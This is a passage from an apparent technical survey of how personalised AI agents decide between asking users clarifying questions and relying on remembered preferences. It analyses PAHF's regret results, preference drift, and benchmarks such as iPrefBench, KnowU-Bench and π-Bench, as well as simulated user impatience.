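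Feedback frequency is a poor substitute for a question count. Suppose one agent asks in 40 of 100 tasks and makes no mistakes, while another never asks and needs correcting in 40. Both have a feedback frequency of 40%. But if a question or a correction takes effort worth 0.15 and a wrong action loses another 0.6, the first agent's total loss is 6 and the second's is 30. Feedback frequency also counts a task only once if it has both a question and a correction. And if an agent wrongly stops asking and nobody corrects it, its feedback frequency falls, which makes it look less burdensome.

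### Results before and after the change

The table gives success rates in the two test phases.

| Agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Questions and corrections (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

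In their discussion, Liang and colleagues give the household scores after the change as 67.9% and 70.5%, but their results table, repeated on their project page, lists those figures under the first test. The correct scores after the change are 68.3% and 68.8%, so the two agents are closer than the discussion implies.

Corrections account for most of PAHF's advantage. Adding them to the agent that asks raises its household score after the preference change by 33.1 points. Adding questions to the agent that gets corrections raises the same score by only 0.5 points, which is less than the reported margins of error. In the other three columns, adding questions gains 2.4 to 3.4 points. Questions help more at the start of phase 1, when agents that could ask made far fewer mistakes than those that had to learn from errors. The final test scores don't include those early mistakes.

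The shopping results don't fit the simple explanation that outdated notes lower scores. The agent with questions only scored 56.0% after the change, more than twice the score of the agent with no memory and well above its own score before the change. This may be because agents can choose to buy nothing. An agent whose notes rule out all three products will choose that option, and will be right whenever the new profile also rules them out, even if the notes give the wrong reasons. Breaking down the scores by correct option would test this. Without that breakdown, the household results are better evidence that outdated notes do harm.

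### Why the agent stops asking

During phase 3, the questions-only agent rarely asked anything, even though it was making systematic mistakes. One published example shows how this happens. Avery asks for a favourite drink, and the agent asks which one and notes herbal tea. Avery's preference later changes to coffee, but the request and the drinks on the counter stay the same. The agent finds its note, sees no ambiguity and brings the tea. Without corrections, it can repeat this mistake indefinitely.

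The agent's instructions encourage it to rely on old notes without re-checking them. The household prompt permits a question only when ambiguity or missing information keeps the agent from working out the right option. In one of its worked examples, a note says the user's favourite drink is Coke, and the model answer is to fetch the Coke without asking. Nothing in the instructions suggests that a note may be out of date. The experiment therefore tests a rule of asking only when memory has a gap, and doesn't show whether a language model would re-check an old note if its instructions allowed for change. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, but a stronger one that followed the same rule would also miss changes in the user's preferences.

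The corrections are unusually helpful. In the examples, the simulated user rejects the tea, explains that the preference has changed, and names the new one. The memory system includes a prompt for detecting such statements, with "changed my mind about" among its sample phrases. A real user might just say "not that one" or drink the tea without comment.

### Changing the model that plays the user

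Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user and GPT-4o still as the agent:

| Agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 31.4% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 26.3% |
| Questions only | 57.8% | 30.4% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| Corrections only | 66.3% | 67.8% | 39.1% | 66.2% |
| Questions and corrections (PAHF) | 73.5% | 68.3% | 39.3% | 67.9% |

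The four agents rank in the same order in every column, and no score moved by more than 5.3 points. Changing the agent to GPT-4.1 while keeping GPT-4o as the user moved scores by up to 13.4 points. In all three pairings, the questions-only household agent scored 9 to 12 points below the agent with no memory after the user's preferences changed. The researchers also show learning curves for a third simulated user, played by Llama 4 Scout.

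The size of the benefit from asking is less stable. With the new simulated user, PAHF's lead over corrections alone grew from 2.6 to 7.2 points in the first household test and shrank from 2.4 to 0.2 in the first shopping test. In shopping, a fixed program writes all the corrections and the language model only answers questions, so the swap should barely affect the two agents that never ask. Their scores moved by at most 0.7 points, while the scores of the two that ask moved by 1.0 to 2.8. So even a swap between two closely related models can change how useful questions appear to be.

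### The theorem limits errors, not questions

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on regret. It rests on these premises:

- The user brings T tasks, and their preferences change at most K times.
- A share γ of the tasks is *ambiguous*, meaning that even the best guess from everything the agent has seen has at least some fixed chance of being wrong.
- On an ambiguous task, the agent may ask up to k questions with m possible answers each. The user always answers truthfully, and each answer divides the probability of a wrong action by at least m.
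- If the agent makes a mistake on an unambiguous task, one correction is enough for it to get all later unambiguous tasks right until the next change.
- Every mistake counts as 1, and the reference is an oracle that never makes any.

The agent then makes at most one mistake per change on unambiguous tasks, and its chance of a mistake on each ambiguous task is at most 1/m^k. Adding these up gives an expected regret of at most

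K + γT / m^k

If k grows like the logarithm of T, the second term stops growing, and regret stays bounded however long the sequence is.

But the formula leaves out the questions. There can be up to γTk questions, so if k grows like log T while γ stays fixed, their number grows faster than the number of tasks. The next table shows an example with 1,000 tasks, 3 changes, one ambiguous task in five, and four possible answers to each question.

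| Questions per ambiguous task | Limit on expected errors | Total questions | Extra questions per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 203 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 53 | 200 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 400 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 600 | 21 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1,000 | 137 |

In the last row, the logarithmic choice asks as many questions as there are tasks. With a million tasks, it would ask two million. If each question carries a penalty of 0.15 and each error a loss of 1, a second question on an ambiguous task is worth asking because it reduces expected errors by 0.19, but a third is not because it reduces them by only 0.05. The agent should therefore stop at two questions per ambiguous task however long the sequence is, so its errors will grow in proportion to T.

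A good memory should improve this outlook, because each stored answer leaves fewer ambiguous tasks. The theorem doesn't account for that benefit, because it takes γ as given and assumes the agent starts its questions from scratch on every ambiguous task.

The experiments also contradict the premise that one correction after a change is enough. The agent with corrections only got about a third of the tasks wrong in the second test in both settings, whereas the premise implies it should have made almost no mistakes. The agent can't learn about shelves from a correction about coffee, and each shopper has preferences about 30 separate features. If they all change at once, the agent may need 30 corrections or more. The experiments also didn't test the advice to ask many questions per task, since the agents could ask only one.

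### Checking old notes from time to time

A companion result is that corrections are *necessary* when preferences can change. In the proof, one of two actions is right at first, and the other becomes right at a random moment. The tasks look the same throughout, so an agent that ignores corrections can't tell when the change happens. It therefore makes at least about T/4 errors on average over T tasks, or about 25 in 100.

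The proof also assumes that the agent never asks a question on a task that counts as unambiguous. Without questions or corrections, the agent can't learn about the change in preferences. The result therefore shows that the agent needs *some* source of new information about the user, which could be a question.

Suppose the agent asks before every tenth task whether its note about the user's preference still holds. Over 100 tasks it asks 10 questions, and after the preference changes it makes between 0 and 9 mistakes before its next check, or 4.5 on average. With a penalty of 0.15 per question, the total loss is 4.5 + 1.5 = 6.0. Checking before every fifth task lowers the total to 5.0, with 2 mistakes on average and 20 questions. If the interval between checks grows like the square root of the number of tasks T, both mistakes and questions also grow only like the square root of T, even if the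 user never corrects the agent.

Corrections still have the advantage in this example if the user notices the mistake and can undo it, because the agent then learns the new preference after one mistake and one correction. Re-checking also becomes a burden when an agent has dozens of notes, so the agent should focus on the old notes that matter most.

The agent can make this choice with the value-of-information rule from the first section if it lowers its confidence in a note over time. An agent that treats its notes as permanent will never become unsure enough to ask again. In the hotel example, a question with a penalty of 0.15 is worth asking once confidence drops below 75%. If the user has a 2% chance of changing their mind between one task and the next, the agent's confidence in an answer that was certain when given falls below 75% after 15 tasks.

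Theorists reached a similar conclusion about bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) explains that a standard algorithm rarely tries options it considers inferior, so it is slow to notice when one of them improves. The paper's algorithm therefore spends a fixed share of rounds trying every option. According to *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025), good standard algorithms try inferior options about log T times in T rounds, whereas detecting changes takes on the order of √(T log T) trials. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 300 trials instead of 9. An assistant can explore more easily than a bandit algorithm because it can ask about coffee without serving it.

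### Preferences about being asked can change too

A user who welcomed questions in a quiet month may resent them in a busy one. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that learns for each user when the agent should consult its memory, use a tool or ask. The program tries each option in proportion to how likely that option is to suit the user best, and it learns from a single score for the whole interaction. But its regret guarantee assumes that the user's preferences are fixed. An agent that has become sure that a user dislikes questions could therefore keep avoiding them after the user has started to welcome them.

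Li and colleagues simulate four users, all characters from television comedies, whose preferences change. Each user has 28 settings for how the assistant should behave, and five of these change over the four months, each after something goes wrong. For example, after an assistant sends a message too early, the user might want to approve similar messages. An agent gets credit for a changed setting only if it chooses correctly both before and after the change, so an agent that never changes its behaviour scores zero on these settings.

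Agents with no memory managed this for 11.2% of the changes. Those that kept their notes in one file and read all of it before acting managed 25.4%, and those that searched a larger store for relevant entries managed 10.8% to 15.0%. When told the current setting, agents scored 98.3%. In two cases that Li and colleagues traced in detail, the user's objection was in the store, but the search didn't find it. In one, a search returned the unwanted reminder but not the user's complaint about it.

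Keeping the old note beside the new one can be worse than having no notes. *TEPA* (2026) tests memory systems on users whose preferences reverse. After a full reversal, a system that only added notes succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no long-term memory, which could still see the user's latest feedback. The old notes were still on topic, so searches kept finding them. PAHF reduces this risk by rewriting the closest note, as long as it picks the right one.

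### Old history treated as current

Agents also rely on outdated information when they could check it without asking the user. *Momento* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 161 service tasks, such as planning and reservations, that depend on earlier sessions. People acted out the earlier sessions, and a language model played the user in the current one. To succeed, an agent had to leave the database in the right state, give a satisfactory reply and make the required tool calls in the right order. With three attempts per task, the best model succeeded at least once on 78.3% of the tasks but all three times on only 47.8%.

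The tool calls that agents skipped most often were mainly those that look up or verify information, such as a customer's membership benefits. Merin and colleagues conclude that the agents treated the session history as current. As in the tea example, a plausible record removed the reason to check.

The evidence is indirect because Merin and colleagues infer the agents' assumptions from missing tool calls, and an agent might skip a lookup for other reasons. Running the same tasks without the history would show whether it causes agents to skip lookups. Merin and colleagues also describe missing tool calls as the main failure, but their success rates show that agents left the database in the wrong state about as often.

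An agent should check with a restaurant if its opening hours may have changed, but only the user can say whether they still like Italian food. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, gave four models a piece of remembered information and a new situation, and asked whether to store the information, use it once, check a source or ask the user. In all twelve combinations of model and prompt, the models recognised a larger share of the cases that called for checking a source than of those that called for asking. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a list of rules, recognised all 18 cases that called for checking and 8 of the 12 that called for asking. Only three of the twelve differences were statistically significant, none of them for a Claude model, so this is only weak evidence that the models are reluctant to ask.

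*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, offers similar evidence. It adds, removes or alters preferences between tasks for 56 simulated users. Claude models averaged 46.0% on ordinary personalised tasks but only 27.4% on those where the agent had to notice that information was missing and then ask the user or look it up. However, the missing information was a fact about the situation, not an outdated preference. Scores also fell as the task sequences went on, but either the changing preferences or the growing history could explain the decline.

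### How much do preferences really change?

PAHF's simulated users change nearly all their preferences at once. An agent that erased its whole memory after the first correction would probably do well in phase 3, but with a real user it would lose many notes that were still true and have to ask about them again.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) measured how much people's preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants described new experiences they were planning. For each experience, they rated six preferences it might affect on a seven-point scale, then rated the same six again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences had changed by at least three points. Some of that change may be ordinary inconsistency in how people answer, and the figure leaves out events after which only one preference changed that much. Even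 so, most new experiences did not produce the kind of broad change that PAHF simulates.

The researchers used these figures to generate six-month histories for 360 simulated users. In one, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but the conversation about the new job doesn't mention the new preference. Models choose which of five replies best suits the user. Where a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference. All 25 models chose that reply more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies. The best model got 52.8% of all questions right. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

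The models in this test could not ask questions, but an assistant could get that sentence by asking the user. The new job is a good time to ask whether the user still wants the same style of advice. If 17.5% of such events bring a change, an agent that asks after each one will find a change about once in six questions. At 0.15 per question, the penalty is about 0.86 per change found. Booking the wrong hotel in the earlier example loses 0.6, so asking after every such event is worthwhile if an unnoticed change would otherwise spoil two bookings.

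## Can agents tell what to ask from what the user's history already shows?

A travel agent who has never met a customer should ask whether she wants a quiet hotel, but an assistant that has booked ten hotels for her, nine of them quiet, probably shouldn't. In the first section's hotel example, asking was worthwhile at 70% confidence but not at 90%, and past bookings can raise an assistant's confidence that much. Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) also point out in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* that people who use an agent over many sessions find it tedious to keep explaining the same preferences.

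But her past bookings don't show how many people are coming on this trip. The agent has to separate the details it can get from the history from those that only the user can supply. *iPrefBench*, which researchers at Apple and Ohio State University released in October 2026, tests this directly.

### How iPrefBench labels missing details

iPrefBench has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps. The phone belongs to one fictional user, Jordan Avery. Before each task, the agent reads a log of 3,051 past events, such as payments, messages, workouts and restaurant reservations. Each request leaves something out, and the researchers label every missing detail in one of two ways:

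- An *inferable* detail follows from a clear pattern or a plain fact in the log.
- An *ask-only* detail is known only to the user, usually because it concerns the present occasion.

The average task has about two inferable details and 0.89 ask-only ones, and 76 of the 130 tasks have at least one ask-only detail. Human reviewers checked the labels. If the log gave weak or mixed evidence for an inferable detail, they edited the data until it showed a clear preference. For ask-only details, they tried to choose values that differ from the app's pre-filled settings, so an agent that accepts the default will usually be wrong.

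Of the 130 tasks, 34 have an added complication. In 11, the request contradicts the user's habit, and in 10, recent events show that the habit has changed. In the other 13, the user's usual choice is unavailable.

Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user. It has a profile of Jordan and the ask-only details for the current task, and is told to answer only what the agent asks. The researchers checked 89 of its answers by hand. In 86 of them, it answered the whole question from the information it had and volunteered nothing.

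### Recall and precision of questions

The benchmark scores an agent's questions with two fractions:

recall = ask-only details obtained / all ask-only details

precision = ask-only details obtained / all requests for information

Each detail counts once in the numerator, no matter how often the agent asks about it. A language model splits the agent's messages into separate requests, so "What time, and for how many?" counts as two requests.

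Suppose Jordan writes "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The log shows which restaurant that is, but only Jordan knows the time and the party size. The table gives the scores for different ways of asking.

| The agent asks about | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0/2 = 0% | Undefined |
| Party size | 1/2 = 50% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Party size, twice | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Time and party size | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% |
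| Restaurant, time and party size | 2/2 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |

iPrefBench adds up these counts over all tasks before dividing. If an agent asks perfectly here and then silently guesses two ask-only details in the next task, its recall falls to 2/4 = 50% but its precision stays at 100%. High precision therefore means little if the agent rarely asks.

A sensible question can also lower an agent's precision. Inferable details are labeled as settled, so asking whether Jordan still likes the usual restaurant always counts as unnecessary, even before a non-refundable booking. An agent that occasionally asks whether old notes still hold, to guard against preference drift, would therefore have lower precision.

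### Agents ask too little

A task succeeds only if the agent carries out every required operation and gets every personal choice right. The table gives the results for all seven agents, in percent.

| Agent | Task success | Inferable choices correct | Ask-only choices correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
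| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

The agents completed 77.5% to 91.6% of the required operations but did worse on the personal choices, especially the ask-only ones, so operating the phone was not the main difficulty.

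Missed questions are a much bigger problem than needless ones. The percentages are consistent with a total of 113 details that agents could get only by asking. If that total is right, Claude Opus 5 made 76 requests for information in 130 tasks. Fifty obtained a detail it needed and 26 were wasted, but it never asked about the other 63 details. Gemini 3.7 Flash made only 17 requests in the whole benchmark.

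Every agent got a larger share of ask-only choices right than it asked about. Kimi K3 got 39.3% right and asked about 15.9%. The two averages are calculated slightly differently, but some guesses evidently succeeded despite the reviewers' precautions. Task success gives full credit for a lucky guess, which is a good reason to score the questions separately.

The researchers read every failed task and found at least one mistake about the user's wishes in 89% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures and 84% of Qwen3.8-27B's. Sometimes the agent didn't notice that a detail was missing. One agent had to book a round trip for "a few days coming up" and accepted the dates that the app had filled in. In other cases the agent noticed the gap and guessed. An agent asked for a ride with friends assumed a group of at most four, but Jordan needed room for five. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning often included the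 option of asking, but the model then guessed.

A checklist of open choices might help an agent that overlooks details, but not one that notices a missing detail and is too sure of its guess. Agents asked more readily when something visibly went wrong, with 2.3 times as many questions in tasks where the usual choice was unavailable.

### What a clarification phase gains and costs

The researchers also tried a separate clarification phase. Before using the phone, the agent compares the request with the log, lists the details it can't determine from the log, and asks about each one. The last three rows of the table are counts calculated from the published percentages.

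| | Sonnet 5, standard | Sonnet 5, with clarification | Qwen3.8-27B, standard | Qwen3.8-27B, with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Requests for information | 48 | 226 | 34 | 128 |
| Needed details obtained | 29 | 96 | 24 | 78 |
| Wasted requests | 19 | 130 | 10 | 50 |

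With the clarification phase, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 19 more tasks and made 178 more requests, a gain of about 0.11 of a task per extra request. Qwen3.8-27B completed 12 more tasks and made 94 more requests, a gain of about 0.13. If a completed task is worth ten minutes of the user's time, the phase is worthwhile as long as an average request bothers the user less than losing a little over a minute.

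Agents would gain more from each request if they were better at choosing what to ask. Only 67 of Sonnet 5's 178 extra requests obtained a needed detail. If Sonnet 5 had made only those 67 requests and still had the same 19 successes, it would have gained 0.28 successes per request instead of 0.11.

The extra questions did not improve Sonnet 5's accuracy on inferable choices, which stayed at about 74%. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.0%. That rise may be chance, but it points to a weakness in the labels. A detail is labeled inferable if a careful reader could work it out from the log, but an agent that misreads the log more than a third of the time has good reason to ask about some of these details.

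### VitaBench 2.0 and KnowU-Bench

iPrefBench tests whether an agent uses a history that the evaluator supplies in advance. Its simulated phone resets before every task, so a user's answer in one task can't help the agent in a later one. Two other benchmarks have a similar design, although one of them puts its tasks in order.

VitaBench 2.0, by Chen and colleagues, gives each of its 56 users a sequence of at least ten tasks, such as ordering food or booking trains. Between tasks, the agent receives a new batch of conversations and activity records that the evaluators wrote beforehand. The agent updates its memory only from these, so what the user tells it during one task does not carry over to the next.

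The simulated user doesn't know its own preferences. It is instructed to answer questions about them with phrases such as "whatever" or "you decide", so that it can't give away what the agent should infer. On ordinary tasks, asking about a preference is therefore useless, even when the history is unclear and a real person would answer.

Only the *proactive* tasks have prepared answers. In one example, a user who wants strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon orders a coffee for a meeting on the 26th. The history shows the preference but not the meeting's time, so the agent must ask when it is. These tasks come closest to the distinction in iPrefBench, because the agent has to know the user well enough to see what information is missing.

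VitaBench 2.0 does not count or penalise questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3% of tasks on average when it could read the full history, but only 45.4% when it kept its own notes. Even when the researchers gave the models the correct preferences, the Claude models averaged 51.2% and the DeepSeek models 52.7%. Much of the difficulty is therefore in acting on preferences, which better questions would not fix.

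*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated Android phone with four recurring users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The simulated user has a full profile, while the agent sees only a log of past activity. The interaction history resets before every task, so the agent can't reuse answers from earlier tasks.

KnowU-Bench accounts for questions with a measure called *interaction efficiency*. For each task, it divides the agent's score by the number of questions, or by 1 if there were none, and then averages the results. This penalty is odd because the first question doesn't lower the score, but the second halves it. An agent that scores 0.6 without asking gets 0.6, while one that asks two questions and completes the task perfectly gets 0.5. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the log already contained the answer.

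Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate on the 86 personalised tasks, at 44.2%, and asked only 0.4 questions per task. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions but succeeded less often. Yet Chen, Lu and colleagues attribute two thirds of Sonnet 4.6's failures on these tasks to insufficient clarification. In one failed task, the user wanted to remove clothes they disliked from a shopping cart. The log didn't show which clothes the user disliked, and the agent kept browsing the cart without asking.

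### MultiSessionCollab and π-Bench

In MultiSessionCollab, the agent learns from its own sessions. Each of 100 simulated users brings 20 problems in mathematics, logic, medicine or general knowledge, one per session. Only the user can see the problem. Each user also has three lasting preferences about how the agent should respond, such as using bullet points, skipping pleasantries and ending with a one-line summary.

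The agent may ask questions, mostly to find out what the problem is, but it learns the user's preferences mainly from corrections. If a reply breaks a preference, the user objects and won't continue until the agent complies. After each session, the agent writes notes about the user's preferences and reads them at the start of the next one.

Mehri and colleagues count these corrections but not the agent's questions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, notes reduced the average number of corrections per session from 2.98 to 1.96 and raised the share of problems solved from 41.8% to 46.4%. Most of the improvement came in the first five sessions. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B solved slightly fewer problems with notes than without, until the researchers trained it to write better notes.

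They also ran a study with 19 people, who took on assigned preferences for three sessions in a row. With notes, the median conversation shortened from 8 turns to 6 on coding tasks, and from 6 to 4 on a mix of coding, writing and mathematics. Without notes, it lengthened from 8 to 10 on coding and stayed at 8 on the mix. Some participants said the agent personalised less well in the mixed sessions, where it had to carry preferences from one kind of work to another.

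*π-Bench* (2026) is closer to an assistant's working life. Five simulated professionals, among them a pharmacist and a law trainee, each bring 20 tasks to an agent that keeps its files and may consult its memory throughout. Every request leaves out several requirements, such as a file format that the user settled on in an earlier session. The simulated user knows these requirements, and each one ends in one of three ways:

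- The agent meets it without being told.
- The agent asks a specific question about it, and the user answers.
- The agent does neither, and the user has to supply it.

The *proactivity* score is the share of requirements that the agent met or asked about. An agent that meets two of five requirements, asks about one and leaves the user to supply the other two scores 60%. The *completeness* score measures how much of the work the agent finished correctly. GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity, at 67.0%. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness but only 43.1% for proactivity, so it did reasonable work but left the user to supply many of the requirements.

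The researchers tested whether earlier sessions help by rerunning the last task in each group of linked tasks without the sessions before it. Across three models, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by 2.5. Completeness fell less because the simulated user eventually supplies whatever the agent fails to ask about.

π-Bench reports the number of turns but doesn't penalise questions. Since asking earns as much as acting, an agent that asks for the same file format every week gets the same proactivity score as one that remembers it. That is the very behaviour that makes a question wasteful in a long relationship.

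### Which benchmarks test learning through questions?

The table compares the five designs.

| Benchmark | What the simulated user knows | Can later tasks use the answers? | How it treats questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPrefBench | Profile and ask-only details | No | Recall and precision | Best task success 47.7% |
| VitaBench 2.0 | The request, plus prepared answers in proactive tasks | No | Neither counted nor penalised | Best average success 50.3% |
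| KnowU-Bench | Full profile | No | Score divided by number of questions | Best success on personalised tasks 44.2% |
| MultiSessionCollab | The problem and three preferences | Yes, through notes | Counts corrections instead | Notes cut corrections from 2.98 to 1.96 per session |
| π-Bench | Each task's hidden requirements | Yes, through files and memory | Same credit for asking as for acting | Proactivity falls 9.5 points without earlier sessions |

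iPrefBench, VitaBench 2.0 and KnowU-Bench test the use of a history supplied in advance. Agents can ask questions in all three, but only for the benefit of the current task. MultiSessionCollab tests learning across sessions, mainly from corrections.

Only π-Bench lets an agent ask about a lasting requirement and use the answer weeks later. But even if the agent never asks, the user gives it the same information by the end of the session. The 9.5-point drop from removing the earlier sessions doesn't measure how much the questions contributed, because removing those sessions also removes the finished files and everything the user volunteered. ATRBench and ActiveWebPref isolate that contribution better, because their agents learn a hidden preference only if they ask.

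### Does asking less mean that the agent has learned?

An agent that remembers its user's answers should ask fewer questions in later sessions, but an agent that becomes overconfident also asks fewer, as happened with the agents that stopped asking after a user's preferences had changed. A falling question count alone is therefore an unreliable measure of learning.

Counting only questions can make an overconfident agent seem to have learned more than a good one. Suppose a user books ten dinners and always wants the same kind of table, but the party size varies. A good agent asks about both at the first booking and only about the party size at the other nine, for 11 questions in total. An overconfident agent asks both questions at the first booking and reuses the answers from then on. If the party size differs at six of the later bookings, it gets those six wrong. With a penalty of 0.15 per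 question and a loss of 0.6 per wrong booking, the good agent's total loss is 1.65 and the overconfident agent's is 3.90.

The number of requests should therefore fall only to the number of details that no history can supply. In iPrefBench, that minimum is 113 details in 130 tasks, or 0.87 requests per task. Claude Opus 5 asked more than any other agent in the main test, but it made only 0.58 requests per task. If an agent that had worked with a user for a long time asked that rarely, it would suggest that the agent was failing to ask for details it needed.

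An experiment in iPrefBench shows how a growing history can cause this. The researchers varied how much of the log the agents could read. With more history, agents asked fewer questions and their precision rose, but Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%, or from 38 of the 113 ask-only details to 24. Without the recall figures, the change would look like learning. The log contains none of those details, so reading more of it gave the agent no reason to stop asking about them. The long log may have made the agent overconfident or distracted it. The experiment compares separate runs rather than following one agent through a real sequence, but an agent's record of its user grows in much the same way.

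A fall in corrections is better evidence of learning than a fall in questions, at least in MultiSessionCollab, where the simulated user is told to object whenever a reply breaks a preference. Mehri and colleagues also compare the agent in each session with an agent without memory in the same session, so that a run of easy problems isn't mistaken for learning. The same comparison would improve a study of question counts, though an agent could still ask fewer questions because it is overconfident. Corrections would also fall if users stopped bothering to object.

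The most direct way to tell whether an agent is learning or overconfident is to track what happens to each requirement once the agent stops asking about it, which π-Bench already records. An agent that is learning should start meeting those requirements unprompted, while an overconfident one should miss them and leave the user to supply them. The proactivity score captures only part of this, because it stays the same when an agent replaces a question with a correct action. Plotting the three outcomes (asked about, met unprompted and supplied by the user) separately for each session would show both changes.

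## Do simulated users lose patience as people do?

Most of the simulated users described so far answer the twentieth question as readily as the first. An evaluator may subtract a penalty for each question, but these simulated users never show annoyance, end a conversation early or go back to doing the task themselves. Some recent simulators let users stop answering, but the evidence so far suggests that they stop too rarely or at the wrong moments. Nobody has measured how people's patience with a language-model agent changes over weeks of questions.

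### Four kinds of lost patience

The word "patience" covers four things, which affect an agent differently:

- *Effort per question* is the time and thought it takes to read one question and answer it.
- *Accumulated irritation* makes a question more annoying because of the ones that came before it.
- *Leaving the conversation* means that the user stops answering for now but comes back with later tasks.
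- *Giving up on the agent* means that the user never brings it another task.

A fixed penalty per question accounts only for the user's effort in answering. With a penalty of 0.10, ten questions subtract 1.0 from the score, whether the agent asks them in one session or over ten weeks. Suppose instead that the penalty rises by 0.02 with each further question in the same session, to represent growing irritation. Ten questions in a row then subtract 0.10 + 0.12 + … + 0.28 = 1.90, while two questions in each of five sessions subtract only 1.10 if the irritation fades completely between sessions.

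When a user leaves a conversation, the agent can't ask its remaining questions, and if she stops using the agent altogether, it also loses all her later tasks. An evaluator who averages scores over completed tasks will miss the loss of those later tasks, so an agent that drives its user away after three good bookings could score very well. Cumulative regret includes this loss only if the evaluator also counts the tasks she no longer brings.

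### A random stopping point

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about missing details of an image that the user wants. They took long descriptions of photographs and hid 1 to 15 details from each. A simulated user with the full description answered the assistant's questions, and the score was the share of hidden details that the assistant's final description contained.

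Their patient user answers every question. For the impatient user, a program draws the number of questions p that the user will answer, according to

Pr(p ≤ b) = (b / B)^1.5

where b runs from 1 to B, the most questions the assistant may ask. If B is 10, the user answers 6.5 questions on average. The chance that the first answer is also the last is 3%. It is 13% for the fifth answer if the conversation gets that far, and 49% for the ninth.

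This models a mild form of leaving the conversation, because the user still accepts an image based on whatever the assistant has learned, and nothing else is lost. The draw does not depend on what the assistant asks, so pointless questions drive the user away no faster than good ones. Because B grows with the number of hidden details, users with more to explain are automatically more patient.

M R and colleagues trained one copy of the model Qwen3-8B with patient users and another with impatient ones. They expected the copy trained with impatient users to learn to ask its most valuable questions first, but it gained no clear advantage. With impatient users and one question allowed per hidden detail, it recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the copy trained with patient users. When the assistants could also choose when to stop asking, they recovered 57.7% and 61.9%, respectively.

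The researchers then tested the patient-trained assistant and the original model with 76 people. Each person tried to reproduce six photographs and could answer up to 15 questions about each. The median was three answers per photograph. With B set to 15, the formula would give an average of 9.5 answers, and only 9% of simulated users would stop at three or fewer. This comparison is rough because the formula normally takes B from the number of hidden details, which nobody knew here.

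People also answered fewer questions from the better assistant, 2.81 on average against 4.90. M R and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their model of impatience to capture this. They suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, an early stop can be a sign of good questions, but simulating it with a random draw makes it look like bad luck.

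The same experiment shows that even users' effort is hard to quantify. With the trained assistant, people gave 43% fewer answers and finished 18% sooner than with the original, but the conversations contained 37% more words because both questions and answers were longer. A penalty for each question would make the trained assistant look much less demanding, but a penalty for each word would make it look more demanding.

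### Charging for attention

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) separates how often an agent asks from how demanding its questions are. An *interruption budget* caps the number of optional questions in a session. Required steps, such as verifying the user's identity, don't count toward it. Once the agent uses up the budget, it has to continue without asking.

The *user-attention cost* charges between 1 and 3 units for each question:

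1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is a score from 0 to 20 for how easy the question is to read and answer, and v is a score from 0 to 10 for how useful the answer is likely to be. A language model assigns both. It gives a low v if the user has already given the answer, the agent could look it up, the task doesn't need it, or the user can't know it. A clear question about a shopper's unstated size might score r = 18 and v = 9, and so use 1.2 units. A muddled request to confirm the customer's only order, with r = 10 and v = 1, would use 2.4.

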